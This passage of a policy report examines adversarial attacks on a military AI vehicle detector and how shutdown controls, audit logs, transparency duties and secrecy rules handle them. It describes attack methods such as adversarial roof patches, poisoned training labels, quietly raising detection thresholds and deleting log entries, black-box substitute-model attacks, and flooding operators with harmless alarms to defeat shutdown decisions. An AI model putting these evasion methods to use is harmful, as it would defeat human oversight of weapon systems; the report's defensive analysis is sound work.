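A detector's 2% miss rate differs from a 2% dud rate in shells because shells fail by chance, while an enemy can cause the detector to fail. A gunner who fires 100 shells can expect about two duds, and the enemy cannot time them for the worst moment. The detector's failures can all come at once, on the day the enemy chooses. A miss rate measured in peacetime therefore does not indicate the risk that the commander is accepting.

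Armour and radar are better comparisons. Nobody has certified a tank against every missile or a radar against every form of jamming, and enemies search for weak points in both. Armies still buy them after testing them against the best weapons they know of, then change their tactics and equipment as the enemy adapts. A rule requiring a complete security proof would also exclude the ground station's ordinary software.

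The armour example doesn't answer the critic's point that a successful attack on a detector can go unnoticed. A tank crew knows when a missile has pierced the armour, and a radar operator can often see jamming on the screen. But when a patch hides a vehicle from a detector, the operator sees an empty road. The force may go on trusting the detector for weeks, and every drone with the same model has the same weakness.

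So the decision should depend on what happens if the detector fails completely and nobody notices. The British directive leaves room for a refusal on these grounds, since AI "must not be adopted" where the difficulties of assurance present too much risk. A force could reasonably use the detector to suggest places for analysts to look while other sensors watch the same roads, because it would lose little if the enemy found a working patch. It should not rely on the detector to confirm that a road is clear before sending a convoy down it.

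## Human control and shutdown when a system is manipulated

A force that deploys a detector nobody can certify needs a way to limit the damage when it fails. Most guidelines give this job to a person who supervises the system and can switch it off. Switching it off works whatever the cause of the fault, so an operator who sees boxes appearing over empty fields doesn't need to know whether an enemy altered the weights or an update went wrong.

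A shutdown control protects against attack only if the operator can notice the manipulation, has time to act, has a channel that the attacker does not control, and can stop the system safely. An attacker can look for the weakest of these conditions and target it, whereas an accidental fault would defeat one only by chance.

### What the guidelines require

| Text | Force | What it asks for | Hostile causes it names |
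|---|---|---|---|
| US principle "governable" (2020) | Ethical principle for Pentagon staff | Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour | None |
| Political Declaration, measure on failures (2023) | Political commitment | Much the same abilities, with deactivation as one example of a response | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Internal order on weapon systems | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off; anti-tamper mechanisms; cybersecurity | Cyber-attack, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing, decoys |
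| Japan's items B-1 and B-6 (2025) | Internal guideline for development projects | Operator control; a mechanism to reduce the risk of malfunction or serious failure | None |

The American principle and the Declaration probably cover attacks, though neither mentions them, because an intruder who shifts the detector's boxes makes it behave in a way its owners never intended. But both texts refer to systems that "demonstrate" unintended behaviour, and a detector can leave out a truck without showing the person watching any sign of a fault.

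The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) has the fullest rules. Its definition of failure covers enemy action as well as coding errors and human mistakes, so staff who must minimise failures have to plan for all of these. They must match anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity to the harm that could result from an unintended attack or from "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". AI in a weapon must also be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or request further input from the operator.

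The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive was narrower. It referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which describes a hijacking. Someone who poisons the training footage interferes with the system's operation without taking control of it, so the newer wording fits attacks on models better.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. A vehicle detector on an armed drone is covered even if the operator picks every target, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that points out possible targets. The same detector on an unarmed surveillance drone is not covered, although officers might use its output to direct a strike from another aircraft. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would close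 much of this gap.

The 2023 text may have changed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the latest update. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the memorandum calls for AI systems to "respect the chain of command". The 90 days ended on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the new version, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for a replacement.

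Japan's Ministry of Defense has reviewers ask whether the design allows operator involvement and control at an appropriate time and to an appropriate degree (B-1), and whether it includes a safety mechanism against malfunctions and serious accidents (B-6). Neither item mentions switching the system off. A shutdown switch would be an obvious answer to both questions, but a project could give others. The word "malfunction" also fits poorly with a successful roof patch, because the patch deceives the system without breaking it.

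### Whether the operator would notice

An operator can spot a false detection more easily than a missed one. If the vehicle detector marks a barn as a tank, the operator can look at the barn, but if it misses a truck, nothing prompts the operator to check.

Random checks of the raw video would help. Suppose the operator inspects 2% of the road segments that the detector reports as empty, and always recognises a truck when one is there. A single hidden truck then has a 98% chance of going unnoticed. If the enemy hides 40 trucks in different segments, the operator has about a 55% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Spot checks therefore make it risky for the enemy to use a patch on a large scale, but they are unlikely to find a single important vehicle.

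These figures assume an alert operator, and automation bias lowers them. If the operator glances at the video expecting an empty road and overlooks half of the trucks, the effective rate of checking falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of discovering the 40-truck deception falls from 55% to 33%. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warns that opaque recommendations from systems that advise commanders can also bias the people who receive them towards acting. An enemy who can insert false tanks into such a system might exploit that bias, whereas an enemy who hides real tanks needs the operator to do nothing.

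The strength of the bias will vary with the task and the crew, so a ministry needs figures from its own operators. Item B-2 of Japan's guideline calls for measures against excessive reliance, and its appendix suggests a nine-question test of how far people trust a system, with statements such as "I understand the system's limitations." The answers show what operators believe about themselves. A better measure would be an exercise in which the organisers secretly delete some real trucks from the display and count how many the operators find.

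Projects also have to include such checks in their requirements. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, with an emphasis on real-time monitoring, but it does not have the force of an instruction. KJZZ reported that in the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, officials on six had identified risks in operational use, and officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets.

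Even an alert operator who checks often can fail if the video is false. A hacker with access to the ground station could replay yesterday's footage of an empty road, so that the operator and the model receive the same wrong picture. The operator would then need information that does not pass through the ground station, such as reports from a patrol or data from a radar with its own link.

Attacks on the model itself may be uncommon. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, judged many attacks designed to hide objects infeasible in real operations because they require too much knowledge and impractical means of delivery. The mixed results of the 2026 printed-patch trials fit that conclusion fairly well. However, the conclusion does not apply to a hacker who raises the detection threshold.

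### The Chinese merchant vessel

US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe the vessel was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. The system had access to government signals intelligence and open-source data, and the article cites the case as an example of the risks of combining different sources.

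This account describes an error, which could have come from the data, the system's output or the analysts' reading of it, and nothing in it points to manipulation. It is also too brief to show that human control worked, since it leaves out who stopped the boarding and why.

Still, someone could have caused the same mistake deliberately. An enemy who wanted trouble between Washington and Beijing could plant a false shipping record or social media post in open-source data. A shutdown control would have been little use in either case, because the system was working as usual and nobody had yet noticed a problem. The analysts needed a second source on the cargo that the AI system had not already used, since two reports based on the same forged record don't confirm each other.

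### Whether there is time to act

A drone operator watching a road may have minutes to act on a suspicion, but much less time once a weapon is in flight. A missile travelling at 250 metres per second covers five kilometres in 20 seconds. If the video delay is one second, the operator takes ten seconds to see that the target is a bus, and the abort command takes one more, eight seconds remain. A missile 2.5 kilometres away arrives in ten seconds, before the operator can abort the strike. If an attack makes the model confuse a bus with a tank only at short range, the operator has no chance to intervene.

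Defences against incoming missiles are harder still to supervise. If 30 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator has two seconds for each, which is enough to stop the whole defence but not to judge each shot. Under Directive 3000.09, supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against such attacks do not need the senior review, in which three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. They must still meet the U.S. Department of Defense's rules on tampering, cybersecurity and deactivation. The exemption is understandable because a slower defence would not work, but it lets senior officials skip review of some of the systems in which an operator has the least time to catch a manipulation.

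American doctrine may be moving further in this direction. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the revised principles, the Pentagon envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a human now initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Under the doctrine, the armed forces are also to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*.

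Having a person only monitor attacks, instead of starting each one, would make manipulation more rewarding. A confused or distracted operator delays an attack they have to start, but a distracted operator who is only monitoring lets it proceed. An enemy could then flood the operator with harmless alarms while a manipulated model started an attack on the wrong vehicle.

### A channel the attacker does not control

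The "off" button on an operator's screen is usually part of the software that runs the detector. An intruder who controls that software can disable the button, or make the screen show that the detector is off while it keeps sending coordinates to other units. Directive 3000.09 requires clear feedback on a system's status, but operators can't rely on that feedback if an intruder controls the computer that produces it.

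Engineers can separate the shutdown control from the system it stops. A physical switch that cuts power to the computer running the model does not depend on that computer's software. On a drone, a second radio with its own encryption key could carry the stop command, though an enemy who jams every frequency would block both radios.

Designers therefore have to decide what the drone does when it loses contact. If it carries on, an enemy can use jamming to prevent the operator from stopping a manipulated drone, but if it stops, jamming can disable one that is working properly. The right choice depends on the mission. A weapon that has yet to receive permission to fire should normally stop, because firing on the wrong target does irreversible harm, while a surveillance drone could keep recording and let analysts check the footage later.

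Attackers can also target the stop command itself. If every detector in a fleet shares one shutdown key, a thief who obtains it may be able to switch them all off. Separate keys limit the damage but give an operator more to manage in an emergency. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown prevents a lone saboteur from ordering one, but it also takes time.

### Whether stopping is safe

Turning off the vehicle detector on a surveillance drone is fairly safe because the drone keeps flying and the operator still has the video. But the detector may cover 200 kilometres of road in an hour, while an analyst covers ten, so the force loses 95% of its coverage. Turning off a ship's defence during a missile attack could be fatal.

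The U.S. Department of Defense recognises that inaction has drawbacks, and its directive explains that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. An enemy can also exploit the rule that a weapon must end an engagement or ask for input when it cannot stay within its limits. If a weapon uses satellite navigation to check whether it is inside its permitted area, an enemy can send false signals that make it appear to be outside. Ending the engagement then probably protects both civilians and the intended target.

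An enemy may want this result. Suppose leaving a manipulated detector running does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary shutdown. A commander should order a shutdown whenever more than one alarm in ten is genuine. In an ordinary month, one real manipulation and one natural fault each set off an alarm, so half the alarms are genuine and the commander should shut the detector down every time. The enemy then paints strange but harmless patterns on 18 old cars, and each sets off another alarm, so only one alarm in 20 is genuine. If the commander still responds to every alarm, the detector is shut down 20 times. If the commander applies the one-in-ten threshold, the detector keeps running through all 20 alarms, including the genuine one.

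Better alarms and less disruptive shutdowns would make this trick less effective. The detector could keep showing its boxes, marked as unreliable, while an analyst looks at the video and a second model examines the same frames. Because the Political Declaration names deactivation only as an example, an intermediate step like this would satisfy it. Automatic limits would also satisfy it, such as a rule that the detector's output may direct a camera but not a weapon until someone has cleared the alarm.

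A fallback also has to work when it is needed. The Atlantic Council recommends that NATO keep the ability to pass information over rehearsed secondary systems, rather than just make digital copies of all its existing procedures. It also warns that people may lose skills as they delegate tasks to machines. Analysts who have not searched raw video for two years will search more slowly than the ten kilometres an hour a planner has assumed. Regular exercises with the detector switched off would maintain their skills and show how much coverage remains without it.

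How long the outage lasts depends partly on how quickly the model can be reprogrammed. Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and officials must verify this before they field a weapon that needs senior approval. Quick reprogramming makes a shutdown less disruptive, provided that the engineers know what went wrong and have clean data. If they lack both, the force may have to choose between using a detector it distrusts and having none.

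### Effects between states

Switching off a manipulated system can also change what a rival government believes. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, examines how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure may affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. It argues that most research on AI and strategic stability has focused on the benefits of working AI, so proposals for governing military AI rarely address the risks of disruption. It recommends measures to make attacks less likely and less harmful.

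Shutdown duties influence each of the four effects. A threat to respond to an invasion is less credible if the invader believes it can make the defender's drones shut down. Escalation becomes more likely if a commander who loses the detector assumes that an invasion has begun and fires first. SIPRI similarly warns that military AI outside nuclear weapons can shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and so raise the risk of a miscalculation that ends in nuclear escalation.

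The Atlantic Council is less alarmed, because it expects escalation to depend on physical damage and casualties rather than on whether a system uses AI. In its workshop, participants ranked responses to an imagined attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They most preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by missile or air strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons, and regarded a nuclear electromagnetic pulse as unacceptable. The ranking shows what experts prefer in a workshop, and is weaker evidence of what a commander would do under attack with failed displays and little time to decide.

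Officers who learn that an enemy fooled one detector may stop using others that are sound, and allies may doubt any intelligence those detectors produce. A government may not know whether it faces an attack or a fault, let alone who was responsible. Cutting the power immediately can also erase the computer's memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder. If the danger allows a few seconds' delay, operators should save the current weights, settings and recent frames before they switch the system off.

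## Transparency: what must be shown, and to whom

Operators save weights, settings and frames before switching off a suspect detector, but these are useful only to someone who has permission to read them and earlier records to compare them with. Guidelines on military AI usually treat both requirements as a matter of transparency, a word that covers several duties.

Different groups need different information about a military AI system, and a ministry can answer any one of them fully while telling the others nothing. Suppose the vehicle detector labels a bus as a tank and an officer orders a strike on it. The operator needed to know before the strike how far to trust the label. Engineers need the training data and logs afterwards to find out whether somebody tampered with the model. An ally that uses maps made with the same detector wants to know whether they are wrong too. A parliamentary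 committee asks whether the ministry followed its own rules, a court may ask whether anyone broke the law, and researchers ask how often this happens.

| Audience | What they see | What it is for | Where the duty appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Scores, uncertainty, known limits, reasons for an output | Deciding whether to rely on the output now | Japan's B-2; UK principle "understanding" |
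| Defence engineers and auditors | Design, data, full test results, changes, incidents | Checking the work and finding tampering | Political Declaration; US principle "traceable"; Japan's B-4; JSP 936 |
| Allies | Intended uses, limits, evidence of testing | Deciding whether to use the system or trust its output | JSP 936; NATO's planned certification |
| Legislatures and courts | Uses, incidents, evidence of compliance | Holding ministers and commanders to account | JSP 936, through ministers; reports to Congress |
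| Public and researchers | Policies, general uses, summaries of tests and incidents | Debate and independent criticism | Political Declaration; JSP 936, within security limits |

### Explaining an output to the operator

*Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, a 2024 policy brief from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes explainability from traceability. Explainability means that users can understand a system's outputs. Traceability means that people can follow how developers built the system, including where the data came from and how they tested it. An operator mostly needs explainability, while an auditor mostly needs traceability.

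One way to explain a detection is to cover part of the image with a grey square, run the model again and see how the score changes. If a truck's score drops from 0.82 to 0.35 when the square covers its wheels, the model was relying heavily on the wheels. This method could also expose an adversarial patch. A truck with a patch on its roof might score 0.2, then 0.8 once the square covers the patch. But no one would have a reason to pick out that frame, and testing every frame would be impractical. With 400 positions for the square and 30 frames a second, the computer would have to run the model 12,000 times a second.

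The UK Ministry of Defence treats understanding as a combination of transparency and explainability, and acknowledges that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision in human terms. It relies on testing instead, arguing that what matters is how well the system performs. This is realistic, but a list of the conditions in which a detector fails would probably help an operator more than an accuracy figure or a map of which pixels mattered.

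Under the British directive, teams must work out how much each group needs to understand, and model outputs "should" include uncertainty in a form those people can follow. Staff must also label any document or image made with the help of AI. An officer who receives a map of enemy vehicles should therefore be able to tell that a model helped to make it, even without having seen the detector's screen.

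### What defence staff must be able to audit

The Political Declaration, as reprinted by Japan's Ministry of Defense, says states should ensure that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI are "transparent to and auditable by the relevant defense personnel". This measure does not call for transparency to allies, parliaments or the public. It also lets each state decide which personnel are relevant, so a ministry that counted only the project office would have the people who built a system auditing their own work.

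The Declaration's measure closely follows the Pentagon's slightly broader "traceable" principle, under which relevant personnel should understand how AI operates as well as how engineers developed it. NATO's 2021 principle of "explainability and traceability" calls for AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent, with checks by the alliance or its members. Australia's 2026 policy applies the Declaration's measure to defence department staff. Its documented handovers also give an auditor a list of the officers who were accountable for a system at each stage.

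Under the first of two questions in Japan's item B-4, reviewers check whether the project has made clear the processes, methods, data and algorithms used to build the system, and whether a mechanism is "in place" for checking their validity later. The B-5 question on security controls is weaker because it covers only whether the project has considered them, so a team could face a stricter test of its record-keeping than of its security. Good records would at least let a reviewer see how the team built the detector it says it has protected.

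The second question is whether the project has clearly defined "the person responsible for accountability" in the development organisation. The awkward wording probably translates a Japanese term for accountability that literally means a responsibility to explain. Because the development organisation can include companies, this person may work for the supplier, whereas Australia's Accountable Officer is an official. If a detector failed in Japan, the ministry would know whom to ask about the training data, but that person would not necessarily have authority over how the armed forces used the detector.

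B-4 mainly covers how developers build a system. It doesn't call for a record of every detection and change of settings once the system is in service, so a project could meet B-4 and still leave investigators unable to reconstruct what happened on the day of a strike.

All these texts are hard to apply to commercial language models, because defence staff cannot audit training data that a vendor keeps secret. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to assure and document the provenance of all training and test data, including data from third parties. A team that wanted to use a model with secret training data would have to tailor that requirement and manage the extra risk. Where only the Declaration applies, a ministry could legally buy the model.

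### Model cards, data cards and logs

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developers built and tested it, and where it fails. A data card does the same for a dataset. Japan's Ministry of Defense suggests using Hugging Face's free templates for both to meet B-4. The UK Ministry of Defence has its own model card template. It requires developers to supply information about every model intended for real-world use, including its assumptions, dependencies and known weaknesses, but they do not have to use a card.

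A model card for the vehicle detector might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, with fingerprints of the weights and settings |
| Who answers for it | A named engineer at the supplier and a named officer |
| Intended use | Marking vehicles in daytime colour video for a human operator |
| Uses ruled out | Directing a weapon; confirming that a road is clear |
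| Training data | 400,000 frames from two regions, with no snow; see data card |
| Ordinary tests | At a threshold of 0.6, misses 5% of trucks in clear weather and 30% in fog |
| Attack tests | 500 hours with access to the weights; roof patches hid the truck in 40% of trials |
| Changes since version 3.1 | Retrained on newer trucks; threshold unchanged |

The data card would add which aircraft filmed the frames, where and when, which firm labelled them, and what the engineers discarded. These cards help a new owner know what to expect from a system, while a bill of materials lists its parts. For example, a squadron that received the detector in December could see from the card that nobody had trained it on images of snow.

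Cards describe a model at release. An audit log automatically records who did what afterwards and when, such as who loaded a new model or changed the threshold. For the strike on the bus, investigators would want the log to show which version was running, what score it gave and what the operator saw.

A card is only as reliable as the people who write it. The company that unknowingly employed a hostile labeller would honestly describe its data as clean. An auditor therefore needs to see the records behind the card, such as the raw test results and the labels.

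### Finding tampering by comparing records

Comparing two records that should agree helps an auditor expose tampering. Suppose each labeller marks 50,000 frames, and the supplier gives 5% of them, or 2,500, to a second person without telling the first. If honest mistakes cause disagreement on 1% of these, the auditor expects about 25 disagreements for each labeller. If one labeller deletes the boxes around trucks with yellow crosses in 300 frames, that adds about 15 more. The auditor might attribute 40 disagreements to carelessness, but looking at the frames would reveal the same cross in about 15 of them. This works only if the supplier has kept both sets of labels and knows who made each one.

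An intruder can attack the records too. Someone might raise the detection threshold to 0.99 at night, return it to 0.6 before morning, and delete both changes from the log. Engineers can make such deletions visible by chaining the entries together. The software gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ),

where eₙ is the entry, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the function that computes fingerprints. Deleting one entry changes every fingerprint after it. An intruder who controls the computer can recalculate them all, so a second office should regularly take a copy of the latest fingerprint. A rewritten log will not match the copies, although the intruder can still alter anything added since the last one.

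The chain does not help if the intruder switches off logging before changing the threshold. An auditor would then need a different record, such as the list of detections, which might show that they fell from 120 an hour to two on a busy road.

These records would also help an enemy who stole them. An enemy who read the model card above could wait for fog before moving 40 trucks, and expect the detector to miss 12 of them instead of two. The data card would show where drones had flown. The names of the people responsible for the system could help an enemy choose whom to deceive or blackmail. UNIDIR suggests that states consider a national repository of approved training data, which would make data quality easier to trace but would also give anyone trying to steal or poison the data a single place to attack.

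Dividing up the records is a better defence than keeping none. Without records, a ministry might never find the hostile labeller, and an enemy can still learn about the weakness in fog by trial and error. Operators need to know about that weakness but have no use for pictures of the patches that worked. The British directive allows this division because it accepts that different groups may need different views of a model. Storing the logs and the copied fingerprints under separate control also prevents one corrupt administrator from altering both.

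### What allies can expect to see

Allies need enough information to decide whether to use a system or rely on its results. If two countries fly drones with the same detector and both report an empty road, a commander may treat the reports as two independent confirmations. If the countries share the model's name and version, the commander can see that the same patch on a vehicle's roof could have fooled both drones.

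The UK Ministry of Defence asks more of its allies than it promises them. Before British forces use foreign AI or data, the senior officer for responsible AI must be satisfied that it meets British policy, which includes providing a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance. When Britain shares its own AI, that officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the recipient will use it in line with British policy. The ministry says it is vital that allies understand shared technology, but does not specify which test results they will receive.

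NATO could standardise some of this. In November 2024 the British ministry reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. With certification, allies would not have to examine every system, and owners could keep their test results to themselves. Its value for security would depend on what the standard required. An ally that receives a certified detector would still want to know whether a red team had attacked the model, with what access, and when.

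### Reports to legislatures and courts

Legislators need to know what a ministry uses AI for, what has gone wrong and whether officials followed the rules, but they seldom need a model's weights.

In Britain, the boards of the Ministry of Defence's main branches must give its second most senior civil servant a yearly statement on AI ethics, backed by "auditable evidence". Senior leaders must also keep evidence of their decisions about risk. The ministry says these steps assure ministers, and through them Parliament, that its use of AI is safe and responsible. Parliament therefore receives a minister's assurance, while the evidence stays inside the ministry. Members could ask for more, but the directive gives them no right to see the vehicle detector's attack tests.

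The report that the US Congress requires under section 1512 is more specific, because it must identify security gaps. An independent auditor with access to projects, such as Australia's Auditor-General, can also find what official statements leave out, as the American survey of ten AI projects did.

Courts need records that nobody has rewritten since the event. If only the defence ministry holds the log of a strike, lawyers for the victims can argue that officials might have changed it. A chained log is more convincing if an outside body, such as a court office, holds copies of its cryptographic fingerprints, which would reveal nothing about the log's contents. UNIDIR recommends audits, and outside reviews where appropriate, partly to provide forensic evidence for formal investigations of serious incidents. It also wants each state to record the facts of an incident, who was involved and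 how they responded. These records are for the authorities, so a legislature would have to ask for them or pass a law requiring their disclosure.

### Whether anyone promises anything to the public

The American and NATO principles and Japan's B-4 contain no commitment to inform the public. States that endorse the Declaration do commit to publishing appropriate information about how they carry out its measures, including the one on auditability. But each government decides what is appropriate, and could argue that publishing a general policy is enough. Japan and Australia have both published detailed policies, which explain how a ministry intends to review a vehicle detector but not whether any particular detector passed.

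The UK Ministry of Defence goes further in principle. Because it wants people to see that it uses AI ethically, its directive requires it to develop evidence of this and share it as openly as security allows. The directive also lists civilians among the groups that may need to understand a system. However, it doesn't set a publication schedule or give outsiders a way to challenge a refusal to disclose information. Staff must also consult the ministry's AI policy unit before they communicate publicly about ethically sensitive work.

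One British rule does provide for disclosure to the public, though only as recommended practice. If AI helps to produce official statistics, the ministry should say so in the technical annex. A researcher studying a published count of incidents could then ask how the model had classified them.

The directive itself is an example of partial openness. The ministry published it in full except for references to other internal policies, which it replaced with "extant internal policy". Outsiders can learn that the AI rules apply alongside existing security rules and that Secure by Design is compulsory, but not which documents contain those security rules. They therefore can't judge from the directive whether the combined requirements would have caught a false label.

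### Proposals to publish and share more

UNIDIR's advice, which draws on discussions with officials from all five UN regional groups, is not binding. UNIDIR leaves each state to decide whether to publish its strategy for AI in security and defence, and suggests a public version alongside a fuller classified one. It also proposes that states consider publishing reports on how they test and evaluate their systems, with the sensitive parts removed. It lists publishing reports on the use of AI in surveillance as a good practice. Reports on compliance with international law, it says, can be either public or internal.

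A public test report on the vehicle detector could disclose that a team independent of the supplier had spent 500 hours attacking it with access to the weights, and that engineers had changed the design as a result. It could leave out the miss rates, the patterns that worked and the conditions in which the detector performed poorly. Researchers would learn whether anyone had tested the model against a capable opponent, and the report would be of little use to an enemy designing a patch to fool the detector. But readers would still have to trust the ministry's account unless an outside body had checked the underlying records.

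UNIDIR also sees sharing information as a way to build confidence between states. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, explains in *Responsible by Design* (2025) that this is difficult because classification makes an adversary's technology harder to assess, though it also makes such an assessment more valuable. A rival can't easily tell whether a published report is honest, although a government that publishes a false one risks exposure later.

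The commission recommends a central network of experts that could maintain "trusted repositories", watch for new developments and support confidence-building measures. The network is also meant to spread knowledge to states with less capacity. If a repository covered attacks, a ministry that had caught someone sabotaging its training data labels could describe the method without naming the system, and others could check their own data. More detailed descriptions would also be more useful to other attackers.

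GC REAIM also wants states to commit, through national declarations or an international agreement, to keeping decisions about the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Rivals would learn from a declaration what a government intends, but they could not inspect the systems behind it. For wider exchanges, the commission proposes a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society, starting from a yearly REAIM meeting. The United States and China, two of the largest military powers, might contribute little to it, since neither endorsed the 2026 summit's text.

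## Secrecy: the reasons for it and how it is combined with scrutiny

A government that joined such a dialogue would still withhold most of what it knows about its own systems. Ministries usually cite national security, but they also have other reasons for withholding information about military AI.

### Reasons for withholding information

A ministry may want secrecy to protect a capability. If an enemy learns that the vehicle detector can find trucks at night, it will stop moving them at night. The ministry may also want to hide a weakness, such as the detector's poor results in fog, or need to protect the source of its data. Some of the training footage could come from an ally or a hacked roadside camera, and publishing a few frames might reveal that.

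Secrecy also has commercial and personal motives. The supplier may have spent years on its training method and not want competitors to copy it. An official may want to hide that the project skipped its attack tests.

Each reason for secrecy justifies keeping information from different people. Protecting a capability requires keeping information from enemies, which is a poor reason to refuse a cleared auditor. A company's property needs protection from its competitors, which a confidentiality agreement can provide while still letting the ministry's reviewers see the training data. Embarrassment doesn't justify withholding information from anyone. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 bars US officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. But the person who decides whether to withhold a document is often the person it would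 embarrass, and outsiders can't check the reason for a refusal without seeing the document.

Sometimes a ministry has both a security reason and a bad reason to hide the same fact. Admitting that nobody had attacked the detector's model in tests would embarrass the ministry, and would also give an enemy reason to try patches. Hiding this adds fairly little security, because the enemy would still have to find a patch that works. But disclosing it would let members of parliament learn that the ministry might have ignored its own rules.

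### The argument for secrecy

The argument for secrecy has three premises: knowing a model's design or failures makes it easier to attack, publication gives the enemy that knowledge, and outside scrutiny does more harm than good. If all three are true, a ministry should publish as little as it can.

Critics of the first premise often cite a rule from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist writing about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Armies lose equipment, and a key is easy to replace when they do. Modern cryptographers go further and publish their ciphers so that outsiders can try to break them. The US government chose its standard cipher, AES, through an open competition and later approved it for top-secret information.

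The vehicle detector has no equivalent of a cipher key. An army that loses a cipher machine can change its keys the same day, but one that loses the detector's weights has to train a new model, and the enemy's patches may work on that too. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore doesn't show that publishing the weights would be safe, but it does mean testers should assume the enemy has them. A ministry can follow the principle by giving its red team full access to the model while publishing nothing.

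Hiding a model's weights also gives it only limited protection. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues used substitute models to attack image classifiers that companies ran as online services. They never saw the weights of MetaMind's classifier, but it misread about 84% of the images they had designed to fool its substitute.

Those images showed handwritten digits, which are far simpler than aerial photographs, and the attackers could query their target. An enemy who has never recovered a drone would have to train a substitute on its own footage, without the detector's outputs, and should expect more of its patches to fail. The first premise is therefore partly right, because secrecy about the design makes an attack harder, but there seems to be no public measurement of how much harder it becomes against a military detector.

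The second premise depends on what the enemy already knows. An enemy can watch the drones fly, collect the wrecks, and read budget papers and company brochures. Publishing a fact it has already learned this way does no further harm. But facts that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, a contract notice might name the detector's supplier, a job advertisement might name the free model that the supplier starts from, and a conference paper might describe the training images. An enemy who read all three could build a good substitute for the detector, even though an official who cleared each document separately would have seen no problem with any of them.

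### What outsiders have found

Outsiders have repeatedly found flaws that insiders missed. In a 2016 trial called Hack the Pentagon, the Pentagon offered hackers cash rewards to attack some of its public websites. They reported 138 flaws that the Pentagon accepted as genuine.

The Clipper chip is a closer comparison because part of its design was secret. The National Security Agency developed it in the early 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the government a way to decrypt them. Five outside cryptographers examined the secret cipher and reported in 1993 that they had found no significant weakness in it. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who had not seen the cipher, showed how users could defeat the government's access. The flaw was outside the cipher that the five had reviewed. The system relied on a checksum with only 65,536 possible values, so a user could forge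 a valid one by trial and error.

These cases count against the third premise, but only for systems that outsiders can reach. Anyone could visit the Pentagon's websites, and Blaze had a device to experiment on. Researchers who read a model card for the vehicle detector could criticise its test plan, but they couldn't try a patch on the detector itself. A ministry would have to hand over the model to get the full benefit of outside scrutiny, and the model is also what would be most useful to an enemy.

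Defenders of secrecy have a good argument for not publishing the known failures of a system already in service. Suppose engineers discover that a striped tarpaulin hides trucks from the detector. They need two months to retrain it, and the enemy would need 12 months to discover the trick unaided. If the ministry publishes immediately, the enemy can use the trick for those two months, but if it stays silent, the engineers will fix the detector before the enemy discovers the trick. If no repair exists, silence still gains 12 months, although the ministry won't know when that time has run out.

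That calculation assumes that the engineers work equally fast whether or not the weakness is published. If nobody outside the project knows about the tarpaulin and the repair slips to 18 months, the enemy can use the trick for the last six months, three times as long as if the ministry had published it. A ministry should therefore keep an unrepaired weakness from the public but tell somebody outside the project who can insist on a repair. Once the repair is complete, the ministry has less reason to keep the weakness secret, unless older versions are still in use or the next model is likely to share it.

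### Legal exemptions

Laws on the transparency of civilian AI mostly leave armed forces out. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Neither reason is about secrecy, but the exclusion affects both security and openness. High-risk civilian systems will have to resist data poisoning and adversarial examples, and their providers will generally have to register them in an EU database. Neither requirement applies to a vehicle detector that only an army uses. If the supplier also sold it to a road authority, the Act could apply to that version.

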